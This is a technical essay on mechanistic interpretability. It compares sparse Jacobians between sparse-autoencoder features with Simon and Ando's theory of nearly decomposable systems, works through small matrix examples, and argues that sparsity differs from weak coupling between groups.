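# Sparse Jacobians between learned features as a test of weak coupling in neural networks

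## Features, Jacobians and what it means for parts to be weakly coupled

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network by finding its internal parts and working out how they produce one another. Much of the work has gone into finding the parts, by training a second network that rewrites the intermediate numbers a language model computes as a short list of "features", each meant to stand for one concept. Research on the connections between features is newer and less settled. One proposal is to measure each connection by a derivative, which is how much a later feature changes per small change in an earlier one, collect the derivatives in a matrix called the Jacobian, and try to push most of them close to zero. A network with few connections should be easier to analyze in parts. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) works out an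 older theory, with economics in mind, of when a system can be divided into parts. It concerns systems whose parts influence one another weakly, which is different from having few connections.

### The residual stream, neurons and features

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream starts as an embedding of the token alone. Every later part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything added so far.

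A transformer layer has two such parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream vector *x* by a weight matrix and adds a bias to get a longer list of numbers, *z* = W₁*x* + b₁. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each number, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds another bias to get the output, *y* = W₂φ(*z*) + b₂. Each number in the middle of this calculation is a neuron. The simplest common choice for φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron at zero is called "off".

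Contributions stay in the sum unless a later part cancels them, so any layer can use the output of any earlier one, and a single MLP is only one of many routes. The stream also carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

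The superposition hypothesis is the standard explanation for why many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as the well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, and when it has more features than dimensions, it uses directions that are only almost perpendicular. Any active feature then looks like a faint activation of several others. If features are rarely active, this interference is also rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out most of the noise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested the hypothesis on small artificial networks, including one with five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active,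 it represented more of them, using directions that were not all perpendicular. A neuron in a network that packs features together this way contributes to several of them at once.

Researchers are again disputing how far this describes real language models. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, called superposition the wrong explanation for the classic mixed neurons, and estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job when positive and negative activations are treated separately. On this view, an apparently mixed neuron usually started with a single meaning and extended to related ones, as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found a single dominant role for most neurons in a related model, but accepted that some are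 truly mixed. The answer depends partly on whether one looks at what triggers a neuron or what it outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that adds the name "John" for two unrelated triggers, the password cracker John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

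However, having readable neurons would not reduce the number of connections between them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. If neurons turn out to be the right units, the problem of connections stays largely the same, since one can take derivatives between neurons as easily as between learned features.

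### Rebuilding a vector from a few features

Researchers usually find feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector *x* from a few directions in a large dictionary. Its encoder computes the feature activations *s* = φ(W_enc *x* + b_enc), one number per feature. Its decoder computes the reconstruction *x̂* = W_dec *s* + b_dec, where each column of W_dec is one feature's direction and is weighted by that feature's activation.

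A sparse autoencoder needs a way to keep the number of active features small. One method is a penalty on the activations, and another is the TopK rule, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. If *k* is 2 and the encoder assigns four features the values 0.2, 3.1, 0.4 and 1.5, TopK keeps the second and fourth. The decoder's output is then 3.1 times the second feature's direction plus 1.5 times the fourth's, plus a constant. Real dictionaries are much larger. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1,000-dimensional vector with 32,000 features, and most of its experiments keep 32 active.

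Training reduces the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. No feature accounts for the error that remains, so an explanation written purely in features omits it. A second gap matters more for what follows: the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features but has no term for how the network computes one vector from another. An SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output can each use only 32 features, even if every one of those output features depends on every one of the input features.

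### A Jacobian worked by hand

To see those dependencies, we can write the downstream feature activations as a function of the upstream ones (those on the MLP's input). The function decodes the upstream activations into a vector, runs the MLP on it, and encodes the result. The Jacobian is the matrix of this function's partial derivatives at one input. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which downstream feature *i* changes with upstream feature *j* when the other upstream features are held fixed.

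Farnik and colleagues derive a compact formula for it from the chain rule:

J = W_enc · W₂ · D · W₁ · W_dec

W_dec comes from the upstream SAE and W_enc from the downstream one, both restricted to the features TopK kept. D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of φ at each neuron; for a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Because the weights are constant, the input affects the Jacobian only through which features are active and the slopes in D. TopK also makes the Jacobian manageable. With 32,000 features on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, but if 32 are active on each side, at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero.

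A very small case shows how much the slopes matter. Let the upstream activations be *a*₁ and *a*₂, and let two ReLU neurons compute

n₁ = ReLU(*a*₁ + *a*₂) and n₂ = ReLU(*a*₁ − *a*₂).

Let the downstream activations be *b*₁ = *n*₁ + *n*₂ and *b*₂ = *n*₁ − *n*₂, with all four features active throughout. At *a*₁ = 3 and *a*₂ = 1, the neurons take the values 4 and 2, so both are on. Then *b*₁ = 2*a*₁ and *b*₂ = 2*a*₂, so each downstream feature depends on exactly one upstream feature. If *a*₂ rises to 4, the second neuron's input is −1, so it switches off, and both *b*₁ and *b*₂ equal *a*₁ + *a*₂.

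| Entry of the Jacobian | Both neurons on (*a*₁ = 3, *a*₂ = 1) | Second neuron off (*a*₁ = 3, *a*₂ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₁ with respect to *a*₁ | 2 | 1 |
| *b*₁ with respect to *a*₂ | 0 | 1 |
| *b*₂ with respect to *a*₁ | 0 | 1 |
| *b*₂ with respect to *a*₂ | 2 | 1 |

The weights are the same in both columns. The zeros in the first came from a cancellation, because *a*₂ raises *b*₁ through one neuron and lowers it by the same amount through the other. Once the second neuron is off, the effects no longer cancel. So the Jacobian at the first input shows no influence of *a*₂ on *b*₁, even though raising *a*₂ from 1 to 4 lifts *b*₁ from 6 to 7. Farnik and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse Jacobian does not by itself imply few dependencies, although a network with few real dependencies must have a sparse Jacobian. They argue from experiments that in practice the two mostly go together.

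### Heat in a building

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates weak coupling with a building that has perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect walls between rooms, and flimsy partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After some hours, those within each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature. The rates of heat flow form a matrix with a row and a column for each cubicle. In Simon's example of eight cubicles in three rooms, the coefficient is 100 for neighbours in the same room and 1 or 2 for cubicles on opposite sides of a room's wall, and no cubicle's coefficients to other rooms add up to more than 6. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable because variables influence each other strongly within groups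 and weakly between them. Ando and Simon had proved, for a general class of dynamic systems, that each group behaves almost independently in the short run and is affected by the others only through their overall state in the long run. For the building, this means that one temperature per room is enough to describe how the rooms affect each other in the long run.

### Three meanings of "few connections"

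Taken literally, few connections means few nonzero entries in the Jacobian. Farnik and colleagues defend this aim by arguing that one can reason about a Python function that takes 5 arguments, but hardly at all about one that takes 32,000. Exact zeros are rare, though, because nothing in the method forces the derivative between two active features to be exactly zero, so they count the entries above a small threshold, such as 0.01. This count depends on the overall scale of the entries. If every entry shrinks tenfold, the count can fall sharply even though each connection is as strong as before relative to the rest.

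The sum of absolute values, or L1 norm, needs no threshold, and it suits training because every entry contributes in proportion to its size. It has the same weakness, since shrinking all entries uniformly lowers it just as removing connections does. Tracking norms that depend mainly on the largest entries helps distinguish the two cases. If those norms hold steady while the L1 norm falls, the weak connections have shrunk while the strong ones remain.

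In the building example, weak coupling depends on where the large entries lie. Influences within a room can be of any number and size, as long as those between rooms stay small. A claim of weak coupling therefore includes a grouping, which has to be found. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, observes that the matrices of real systems are seldom arranged in neat blocks, and proposes sorting their entries by order of magnitude and looking for connected clusters, starting with the strongest links. Grouping is more complicated for a Jacobian because its columns are upstream features and its rows are downstream ones, so a group has to include features from both sides.

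These measures can disagree badly, as three invented Jacobians show. Each has four upstream and four downstream features. Features 1 and 2 on both sides form one group, and features 3 and 4 form the other.

| Jacobian | Nonzero entries | Sum of absolute values | Most that any feature receives from, or sends to, the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring: downstream 1 depends on upstream 1 and 2, downstream 2 on 2 and 3, 3 on 3 and 4, 4 on 4 and 1, always with strength 10 | 8 of 16 | 80 | 10 |
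| Haze: every entry is 0.5 | 16 of 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Two rooms: 10 within each group, 0.1 between them | 16 of 16 | 80.8 | 0.2 |

The ring has the fewest connections, but splitting its eight features into two groups always cuts at least two full-strength entries. The haze has by far the smallest sum, but each of its features is coupled as strongly to the other group as to its own. Only the last matrix is nearly decomposable, even though it has no zeros and the largest sum of the three.

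Farnik and colleagues train Jacobian SAEs, which are pairs of SAEs, with a penalty on the L1 norm of the Jacobian. The penalty favours a small sum of absolute values and few large entries, but the training objective has no term for groups of features. Does the resulting sparse Jacobian justify studying parts of a network separately, as weak coupling does in Ando and Simon's systems? Economists often analyse one market while holding the rest of the economy fixed, and the theorems justify ignoring the weak links. A researcher who explains a handful of features and ignores thousands of others needs a similar justification. If a sparse Jacobian provides it, a penalty during training is enough. Otherwise, the researcher has a shorter list of connections to read, but no limit on what the omitted ones might do at another input.

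## What Simon and Ando proved about weakly coupled systems

Analysing one market while holding the rest of the economy fixed would be trivially correct if the rest had no influence on that market. Simon and Ando proved two theorems, one about the short run and one about the long run, showing when this is still approximately correct if the rest has some influence.

### One matrix, applied at every step

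The theorems concern a system that moves forward in steps, with the same matrix acting at each one. Courtois (1971), in *On the Near-Complete-Decomposability of Networks of Queues*, sets them out for probabilities, which is the easiest version to follow. The system is always in one of *n* states. A row vector *x*(*t*) lists the probability of each state at time *t*, and

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*)Q,

where the entry of Q in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* in one step. Each row therefore adds up to 1. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain. After *t* steps, the vector is *x*(0)Qᵗ, so everything about the system's future is in the powers of Q.

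Now let the states fall into *N* groups, and write

Q = Q* + εC.

Q* has one square block per group along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so under Q* alone the groups would never interact. The matrix C moves probability between groups. Each row of C sums to zero, because C must subtract within groups whatever it adds between them, and no entry exceeds 1 in absolute value. The small number ε sets the strength of the interaction.

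A four-state example is enough to see both theorems at work. States 1 and 2 form group 1, and states 3 and 4 form group 2. Their internal matrices are

[[0.6, 0.4], [0.3, 0.7]] and [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]].

At each step, 99% of the probability in a group stays in that group and moves according to its internal matrix. The other 1% moves to the other group and is split evenly between its two states.

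| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.594 | 0.396 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| State 2 | 0.297 | 0.693 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| State 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.792 | 0.198 |
| State 4 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.396 | 0.594 |

Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, define the degree of coupling as the largest total, for any row, of the entries outside its own block. It is 0.01 here and 0.001 in an eight-state matrix of Courtois's that they use as a test case. They use a total because many tiny entries can add up. For example, a state with a thousand off-block entries of 0.0005 loses half its probability to other groups at every step. Limiting what each state sends is enough because probability is conserved. For other quantities, it is safer to limit what each variable receives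 as well.

### Weak in both directions, or in only one

Courtois's terms are easy to confuse. He calls a matrix "completely decomposable" if, after reordering, it has zeros everywhere outside the diagonal blocks. He calls it "decomposable" if the zeros are all on one side of the blocks, so that earlier groups can influence later ones with any strength but later groups cannot influence earlier ones. Replacing the zeros with small numbers gives "nearly completely decomposable" and "nearly decomposable" matrices, respectively.

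Simon's building belongs to the first type because heat crosses a wall in both directions, but Simon used the shorter name for it. That usage has persisted, so the one-directional case is better called triangular. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, illustrate the triangular case with a numbered series of arms races, in which some countries' decisions also depend on the stocks of arms in lower-numbered races.

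Ando and Fisher proved that the theorems also hold for triangular systems, with one change. In the short run, one can ignore the weak feedback but must keep the strong forward influence. In the long run, one can study the feedback using one variable per group. One can therefore never study a later group in a triangular system without the earlier groups that drive it.

### Fast and slow eigenvalues

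An eigenvalue of Q is a number λ for which some pattern of values, a nonzero row vector *v*, satisfies *v*Q = λ*v*. Each step multiplies that pattern by λ. If λ is 0.3, the pattern is nearly gone after four steps, and if λ is 0.98, it takes about 34 steps to halve. When the eigenvalues are all different, any starting vector is a sum of such patterns, each fading at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

Each group in the example, taken in isolation, has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The matching pattern is the group's equilibrium, which is 3/7 and 4/7 for group 1 and 2/3 and 1/3 for group 2. Each group also has a smaller eigenvalue, 0.3 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2, whose pattern is a surplus in one state and an equal deficit in the other. So Q* has the eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.3.

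The coupled matrix Q has the eigenvalues 1, 0.98, 0.396 and 0.297. The coupling hardly changes the two small ones. Of the two that were equal to 1 without coupling, one is still 1 and corresponds to the equilibrium of the whole system. The other drops to 0.98, and its pattern is a surplus in one group and a deficit in the other.

The same thing happens in general, because the eigenvalues of a matrix vary continuously with its entries. For small enough ε, Q has *N* eigenvalues close to 1, one for each group, and the rest stay close to those of the isolated groups. Courtois measures how far the eigenvalues can move by the smallest gap between any two eigenvalues of Q*, ignoring gaps between those equal to 1. The coupling must be weak enough that no eigenvalue moves far compared with this gap. Otherwise, the eigenvalues for fast and slow changes are no longer clearly separated.

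### The two theorems

The powers of Q separate into one term per eigenvalue:

Qᵗ = λ₁ᵗZ₁ + λ₂ᵗZ₂ + … + λₙᵗZₙ.

The matrices Z₁ to Zₙ are fixed, and only the factors λᵗ change with time. The first *N* terms are the slow ones, with λ₁ = 1, and the rest are the fast ones. Q* has a similar expansion with matrices Z*. Both theorems compare the coupled system with the isolated groups.

**Theorem 1.** For any ξ > 0 there is an ε₁ > 0 such that, whenever ε < ε₁,

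|Zₖ(*i*, *j*) − Z*ₖ(*i*, *j*)| < ξ

for every fast term *k* and all states *i* and *j*.

**Theorem 2.** For any ω > 0 there is an ε₂ > 0 such that, whenever ε < ε₂,

|Zₖ(*i*, *j*) − αₖ(*I*, *J*) · *v**(*j*)| < ω

for every slow term *k*, every state *i* in group *I* and every state *j* in group *J*. Here *v**(*j*) is the share that state *j* has in the equilibrium of its own group in isolation, and αₖ(*I*, *J*) is a number that depends only on the two groups.

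By the first theorem, the fast part of the system behaves almost as it would if the groups were isolated. While the slow factors λᵗ stay near 1, the slow part barely moves, so all the visible change comes from the fast part. During that time, one can study each group alone.

The second theorem applies once the fast terms have died out. From then on, the group in which the system started matters, but the state within that group hardly does. Within each group, the probability is divided in nearly the same proportions as if the group had always been isolated, even though the weak links have had plenty of time to act. Only the total probability in each group still changes. In the example, the pattern that fades at the rate 0.98 divides group 1 in the ratio 0.428 to 0.572, compared with 0.429 to 0.571 in isolation.

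That makes it possible to replace each group with a single variable, its total probability. The rate of movement from group *I* to group *J* is then an average over the states of *I*, with their isolated shares as weights:

q(*I*, *J*) = Σᵢ *v**(*i*) Σⱼ Q(*i*, *j*), with *i* running over *I* and *j* over *J*.

In the example this gives a two-by-two matrix with 0.99 on the diagonal and 0.01 off it. The matrix is correct from the first step because every state in a group sends the same total to the other group, which is Dayar and Stewart's condition for an exactly "lumpable" chain. Most examples don't meet this condition. Suppose instead that state 1 sent 0.02 to the other group and state 2 sent nothing. The outflow of group 1 would then depend on how its probability was divided between the two states. The group would lose a steady 0.9% or so per step only after the division had settled near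 3/7 and 4/7, and one number could represent the group only from then on.

Neither theorem gives a value for ε. Fisher and Ando explain that what counts as "sufficiently weak" coupling depends on how good an approximation one demands. The theorems guarantee that some nonzero degree of coupling will meet any standard short of exactness.

### The example over time

Let 80% of the probability start in state 1 and 20% in state 4, so that both groups begin far from their internal equilibrium.

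| Step | Total in group 1 | State 1's share of group 1 | State 3's share of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 79.4% | 60.0% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 78.8% | 48.0% | 55.9% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 43.0% | 65.2% |
| 34 | 65.1% | 42.9% | 66.1% |
| 200 | 50.5% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Isolated groups, in the long run | 80.0% | 42.9% | 66.7% |

After five steps, the fast factors have fallen to about 1% (0.396⁵) and 0.2% (0.297⁵), and the shares inside the groups are close to their isolated values. About 90% (0.98⁵) of the difference between the groups remains, and it takes 34 steps to halve. Someone who treated the groups as isolated would predict the shares to within about two percentage points at every later step, but would be badly wrong about the totals by step 200.

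Courtois distinguishes four stages. In the first, each group moves toward its own equilibrium. In the second, the groups have reached it and their totals have barely begun to shift. In the third, the totals move slowly while the proportions inside each group stay nearly fixed. In the fourth, the whole system is at equilibrium. Weakening the coupling lengthens the second and third stages but not the first. If the degree of coupling in the example were 0.001, differences inside the groups would still shrink to about 1% of their initial size in five steps, but the difference between the groups would take about 346 steps to halve.

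The two simplifications are therefore available at different times. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues make this point in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, which applies the theorems to models of evolution. At first, one can study the groups separately but has to follow every state inside them. Late in the process, one variable per group is enough, but one can no longer study the groups separately. Both simplifications hold at once only in between. They are easy to confuse because people use the word "modular" for both.

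The construction can be repeated if the groups form larger groups with even weaker links between them, as cubicles form rooms and rooms form a building. The totals at one level then serve as the variables at the next. Courtois requires the time scales to be well separated at every level.

Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, gives a later, qualitative proof that works directly with the powers of the matrix. In the early powers, the rows within each diagonal block become identical. In later ones, every block in a column tends to a multiple of the diagonal block in that column. The example behaves this way. These are the entries of Q⁵:

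| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.409 | 0.543 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| State 2 | 0.407 | 0.545 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| State 3 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.638 | 0.314 |
| State 4 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.628 | 0.324 |

The first two rows already agree to within 0.002 and the last two to within 0.01, but the first pair is very different from the second. In much higher powers, every row approaches (0.215, 0.285, 0.332, 0.168).

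### How large the error is

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, found that the approximation's accuracy depends on the maximum degree of coupling and on the conditioning and indecomposability of the groups, so a small degree of coupling is not enough to make it accurate. Conditioning is how strongly a small change in a group's matrix affects the results computed from it, and indecomposability is how far the group is from splitting into smaller ones. Courtois also derived a procedure for estimates in ε² that uses only the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the groups. Courtois and Louchard (1976) then analysed how accurately one can express the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the whole matrix through those of its blocks and the maximum degree of coupling.

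A change to the example shows that the error also depends on the transitions within a group. If all the probability that enters group 1 lands in state 1 instead of being split evenly, state 1's long-run share of the group is 43.7%, compared with 42.9% in isolation, so the error is still below one percentage point. If we also change the group's internal matrix to [[0.99, 0.01], [0.01, 0.99]], state 1's share is 66.8% in the coupled system, compared with 50% in isolation. The error is now 17 percentage points, although the degree of coupling is 0.01 in both cases.

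The altered group fails because probability moves between its two states about as slowly as it leaves the group. Probability entering the group builds up in state 1 before it can spread. The group's second eigenvalue, about 0.970, is too close to the slow pattern's 0.98 to separate fast changes from slow ones. A better grouping would put states 1 and 2 in separate groups.

Stewart and Zhang (1990), in *On a Direct Method for the Solution of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, reach a similar requirement from numerical analysis. They show that the isolated proportions are accurate to order ε when the groups are well conditioned, and link this to the condition that only one eigenvalue of each diagonal block may approach 1 as ε goes to zero. They use a second condition number for the links between groups, and this number becomes large when some links are far weaker than the rest.

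The groups' totals are much more sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities than the proportions inside the groups are. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, concludes that the limiting distribution of such a chain is "quite sensitive" to these changes but can move only in certain ways. If group 2 in the example loses 2% per step rather than 1%, group 1's long-run total rises from 50% to 67%, while the shares inside both groups shift by less than 0.3 percentage points. A short-run analysis can leave out the weak links, but in the long run they alone determine each group's total.

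### Finding the groups

The theorems assume that a grouping has already been chosen. Eigenvalues can help to find one. Tifenbach's thesis on nearly uncoupled Markov chains considers reversible chains, in which the equilibrium flow between any two states is the same in both directions. If such a chain divides into *m* groups with a degree of coupling of at most ε, it has at least *m* eigenvalues of 1 − 2ε or more. A chain whose second eigenvalue is below 1 − 4ε has no such division, but a second eigenvalue above 1 − 4ε does not prove that one exists.

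The grouping also may not be unique. Tifenbach gives a four-state matrix in which, at a tolerance of 0.05, any two of states 1, 2 and 3 form an acceptable group. At 0.08 the ambiguity disappears, because every state then qualifies as a group by itself. Researchers who report weakly coupled parts should therefore also report the tolerance.

### Nonlinear systems

The theorems hold for linear systems. In 1962, Fisher and Ando knew of only one class of nonlinear systems for which they also held, and Fisher was still preparing that work for publication. His 1963 paper, *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, gives similar results for the long-run behaviour of that class, a set of nonlinear difference equations from a model of prices. Shpak and colleagues first transform a nonlinear model of mutation and selection into a linear one, which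 works when organisms have a single set of chromosomes.

Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, give a more general result. Instead of eigenvalues, they use contraction: a system is contracting if any two copies of it, started differently, approach each other exponentially fast. Their example is a building with two floors and two rooms on each. The temperature of the first room changes at the rate

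f(*x*₁₂ − *x*₁₁) + ε g₁(*x*₂₁ − *x*₁₁),

where *x*₁₂ is the temperature of the other room on the floor and *x*₂₁ that of the matching room on the other floor. The functions f and g₁ can be nonlinear, and the other three rooms have similar equations.

They prove that the simplified description holds for ε below some critical value, provided that the dynamics inside the floors and the slow dynamics between floors are both contracting and the coupling terms do not grow too fast. After an initial period, the temperature differences within each floor stay proportional to ε, and so does the error of a model that gives each floor a single temperature. Unlike the original theorems, this one gives explicit bounds.

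To show what can go wrong, they add an air conditioner between two of the rooms and connect its thermostats the wrong way round, so it pushes the rooms' temperatures apart. With the functions they chose, the critical ε is √2/7, or about 0.2. At half this value, the building behaves as the simple model predicts. At two and a half times this value, it has several equilibria, which the simple model does not have, and at five times, it is often unstable. The failures they show occur well above the critical value, so the bound is safe and may be cautious.

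Bousquet and Slotine also distinguish weak coupling from low-rank coupling, which people confuse with it. In low-rank coupling, a group influences the others only through a few combined quantities, so the matrix of connections between them has low rank. Weak coupling does not require this, and each room can have its own effect on the other floor. One number per floor becomes enough once the differences within each floor have faded, which happens before the weak links have had much effect.

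### What the theorems use

Anyone who wants to carry these results over to a neural network has to check the conditions behind them:

1. **One linear rule.** The same matrix Q applies at every step and whatever values the variables have. Nonlinear versions replace this with other requirements, such as contraction, that must hold over the whole range of values the system can take.
2. **The same variables before and after.** Q is square, and the output of each step is the input of the next.
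3. **A fixed grouping.** Every variable belongs to one group, and the groups stay the same from step to step.
4. **Weak totals between groups.** The degree of coupling, which adds up all the off-block entries of a variable, is small enough for the accuracy required. In a triangular system this applies to one direction only.
5. **Groups that settle quickly inside.** Each group has one eigenvalue near 1, and its others are lower by a gap that is large compared with ε. Ando and Simon's proof also assumes that the eigenvalues of Q are all different.
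6. **Stability.** No disturbance grows without limit. Probabilities meet this condition automatically, but other quantities may not.
7. **The right length of time.** Treating the groups as isolated works only until the weak links have had time to add up. Using one variable per group works only after enough steps for differences inside the groups to fade.

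## How a sparse Jacobian differs from small off-block coefficients

A Jacobian between learned features fails several of these conditions and can meet others only after someone has chosen units, groups and a range of inputs. Farnik and colleagues do not cite Ando and Simon or make this comparison. The matrices, estimates and bounds below without a named source are original and can easily be checked by hand.

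### Groups across two dictionaries

Ando and Simon's matrix has the same variables for its rows and columns, so Courtois reorders both identically to make the blocks visible. In a Jacobian between learned features, the rows and columns come from separate SAEs. Downstream feature 7 has no special relation to upstream feature 7, so one can reorder the rows without reordering the columns.

That freedom can make a single layer look easier to divide than it is. In a cyclic permutation, for example, *n* features form a ring and each depends only on its neighbour, with strength 1. If both sides list the same variables, the ring has no weakly coupled groups, because any group smaller than the whole ring contains a feature that depends entirely on one outside it. Courtois tests a group by its "cohesiveness", the largest eigenvalue of the group's own block, which has to be close to 1. For any such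 group it is 0, because all the influence in the group leaves it within a few steps. But if the two sides list different variables, we can renumber the downstream features to turn the matrix into the identity, which splits into *n* uncoupled pairs, each with one upstream and one downstream feature.

Weak coupling between groups within each layer means little unless the groups stay the same from layer to layer. Suppose one layer averages features 1 and 2 and, separately, features 3 and 4, and the next layer averages 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each layer splits exactly into two groups with no off-block entries, yet after both layers every feature is the average of all four starting values. With 32 features, five such layers can make every final feature depend equally on all 32 initial ones, even though each layer has only two nonzero entries per row and splits into 16 isolated groups.

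Some methods tie the dictionaries of different layers together. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, working backwards from the model's output, but this does not sort the features into groups.

In practice, researchers group features by hand. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw attribution graphs, which show how much each active feature contributes to later ones for one input. They then merge related features into "supernodes". They tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", they merge three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's first letter matters there.

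A supernode differs from a room in Simon's building because its membership depends on the prompt and its members are grouped by their shared role. The members often have similar connections to the rest of the graph, and those connections can be strong. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "digital" supernode, for example, the features for saying "DA" weakened too. This grouping makes a graph easier to read, but it doesn't justify studying one supernode without the others.

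### Counting entries and adding them up

Ando and Simon define near decomposability by off-block elements that approach zero. This definition limits the size of these elements but not their number. Courtois's eight-state matrix, which Dayar and Stewart print in full, has 41 nonzero entries out of 64. Of those 41, 20 link different groups, but the degree of coupling is only 0.001. A row with 100 off-block entries of 0.0001 has the same off-block total, 0.01, as a row with a single off-block entry of 0.01.

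Counting only the entries above a threshold does not solve this. With 32 active upstream features and a threshold of 0.01, a downstream feature can have 32 entries just below the threshold. The count is zero, but the total influence is almost 0.32, which may be negligible if the feature's strong inputs add up to 50 or most of what the feature receives if they add up to 0.1.

Sparse methods and the theory of weak coupling also treat small entries differently. A researcher who wants a short list of connections drops the small ones. Yang stresses that in Simon's account, the weak interactions between subsystems must still appear in aggregate at the next level up. Dropping the 20 off-block entries of Courtois's matrix would leave three systems that never interact, which is accurate only in the short run.

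### Units

A transition probability of 0.01 always means one percent, because the entries in each row add up to 1. A derivative depends on the units of both features. Multiply the upstream activations by the diagonal matrix D_x and divide the decoder directions by the same factors, and the SAE reconstructs exactly the same vectors. Rescale the downstream features by D_y in the same way. The Jacobian changes from J to

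D_y · J · D_x⁻¹,

although the network has not changed.

A two-feature example shows the damage. Let each downstream feature depend on its own upstream counterpart with strength 1 and on the other with strength 0.1:

[[1, 0.1], [0.1, 1]].

If we measure feature 2 in units ten times smaller on both sides, its activations become ten times larger and the matrix becomes

[[1, 0.01], [1, 1]].

After the rescaling, weak coupling in both directions looks like strong coupling in one direction and almost none in the other. Rescaling cannot change the ratio of the product of the two off-block entries to the product of the two diagonal entries, which is 0.01 in both versions, but neither an entry count nor a row total measures that ratio. Ando and Simon's argument is less vulnerable to rescaling, even for quantities other than probabilities, because their matrix has the same variables on both sides.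 A change of units therefore turns Q into DQD⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

Training adds a second problem, because an SAE could reduce a penalty on the Jacobian just by rescaling. Doubling the upstream activations and halving the decoder directions would halve every entry of the Jacobian without changing the reconstruction. Farnik and colleagues prevent this by rescaling each decoder direction to length 1 after every training step, so that an activation of 1 corresponds to a step of length 1 in the space that the SAE reconstructs.

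Even with equal lengths, features can differ in how much they typically move. Farnik and colleagues print examples for some of the feature pairs with the largest derivatives. One pair responds just before the "'t" in words such as "didn't". In its top example, the derivative peaks at 0.40 and the upstream activation at 19.4, so if both peaks fall on the same token, the upstream feature contributes about 7.7. For another pair, whose top examples all contain the word "there", the derivative peaks at 0.33 and the upstream activation at 0.57, so the contribution is at most 0.19, which is 40 times smaller despite the similar derivative.

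Ameisen and colleagues avoid half of this problem by defining an edge as the source's activation times a weight. The upstream unit cancels, and the edges entering a feature add up to its value before the activation function. But a small edge can then mean either a weak connection or a source that is barely active on this input. To describe the connection itself, one can use a typical size σ for each feature, such as its root mean square when active, and replace each entry by

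Jᵢⱼ · σⱼ / σᵢ.

This number gives the change in feature *i*, as a share of *i*'s typical size, when feature *j* changes by its own typical size, so it is the same in any units.

### One matrix for each input

The matrix Q is the same in every state of the system, but a network's Jacobian changes with the input, and each Jacobian may be sparse in a different way. For example, a network could have *n* inputs where the Jacobian for input *t* shifts every feature *t* places around a ring of *n* features. Each Jacobian would have one nonzero entry per row and split into *n* separate pairs of features. Across all *n* inputs, however, every upstream feature would affect every downstream feature once, so no division of the features into separate groups would hold for every input.

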